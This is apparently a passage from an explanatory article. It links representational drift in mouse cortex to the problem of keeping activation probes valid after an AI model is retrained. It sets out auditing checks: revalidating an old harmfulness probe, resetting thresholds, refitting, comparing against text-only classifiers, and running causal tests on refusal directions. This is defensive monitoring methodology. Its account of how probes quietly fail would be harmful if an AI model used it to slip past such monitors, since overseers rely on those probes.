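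Changes are easier to track when a few neurons shift a lot than when many shift a little, because a small change looks like noise. Suppose that 90 neurons each shift their preferred angle by 3°, and that one day's recording can determine each preference only to within 5°. No neuron has clearly moved, and any mistake carries over to the next day. If three of the 90 shift by 90° instead, the total movement is the same, but those three stand out, and the other 87 provide a stable reference for working out their new preferences. Larger populations also help, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of neurons, from 45 pairs among 10 neurons to 4,950 among 100.

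Recordings from mice contained both kinds of change. In the best fit, jumps accounted for about 74% of changes in the parietal cortex, where drift was fast, and 58% in the visual cortex, where it was slower. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.127), and the two sets of recordings came from different tasks, so it is weak evidence that the brain relies on jumps to cope with fast drift. Micou and O'Leary describe their decoder as a best case rather than a model of what the brain does. In the simulations, they gave it the relationship between preferences and activity and the kind of drift to expect.

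They suggest that concentrating training updates on fewer weights in artificial networks could make it easier for later layers to correct for the changes. The simulations do not test this. Changing a few weights can still alter many activations if those weights feed a widely used direction.

### Checks before trusting an old reader

An auditor who wants to keep an old probe should first test it on newly labelled inputs run through the new version. This takes fewer labels than fitting a new probe. If the old probe is right on 90% of 200 inputs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Tsatsos used 450 prompts to fit each probe, which had 3,584 to 5,120 weights. The auditor should also use the new labels to reset the threshold, since false alarms can rise substantially even when the AUC is stable.

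Some of the new labels should be used to refit the probe, to estimate how much a linear probe could recover now. If the old probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information is still there and only the old probe is out of date. If both fail, the information may be gone, or it may have moved to another layer or into a form that a linear probe cannot read. Training may also have changed what the model treats as true or harmful, in which case better alignment between the versions' representations would not restore the old scores.

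Researchers should run the same test on a classifier that receives only the text. If it performs as well as the probe, the probe's success on both versions is weak evidence that the model has kept a representation of harmfulness, because both versions have to represent the words of the prompt anyway.

None of these tests shows that the new version uses what the probe reads. To show that, an auditor has to change the activations along the old direction and check that the new model's behaviour changes as the old one's did. Galichin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on refusal, but Tsatsos did not run one on harmfulness. An auditor needs this causal test to learn what the model treats as true or why it refuses, but a filter for harmful requests can work without it, because the filter only has to recognise the requests, whether or not the model uses the same information.
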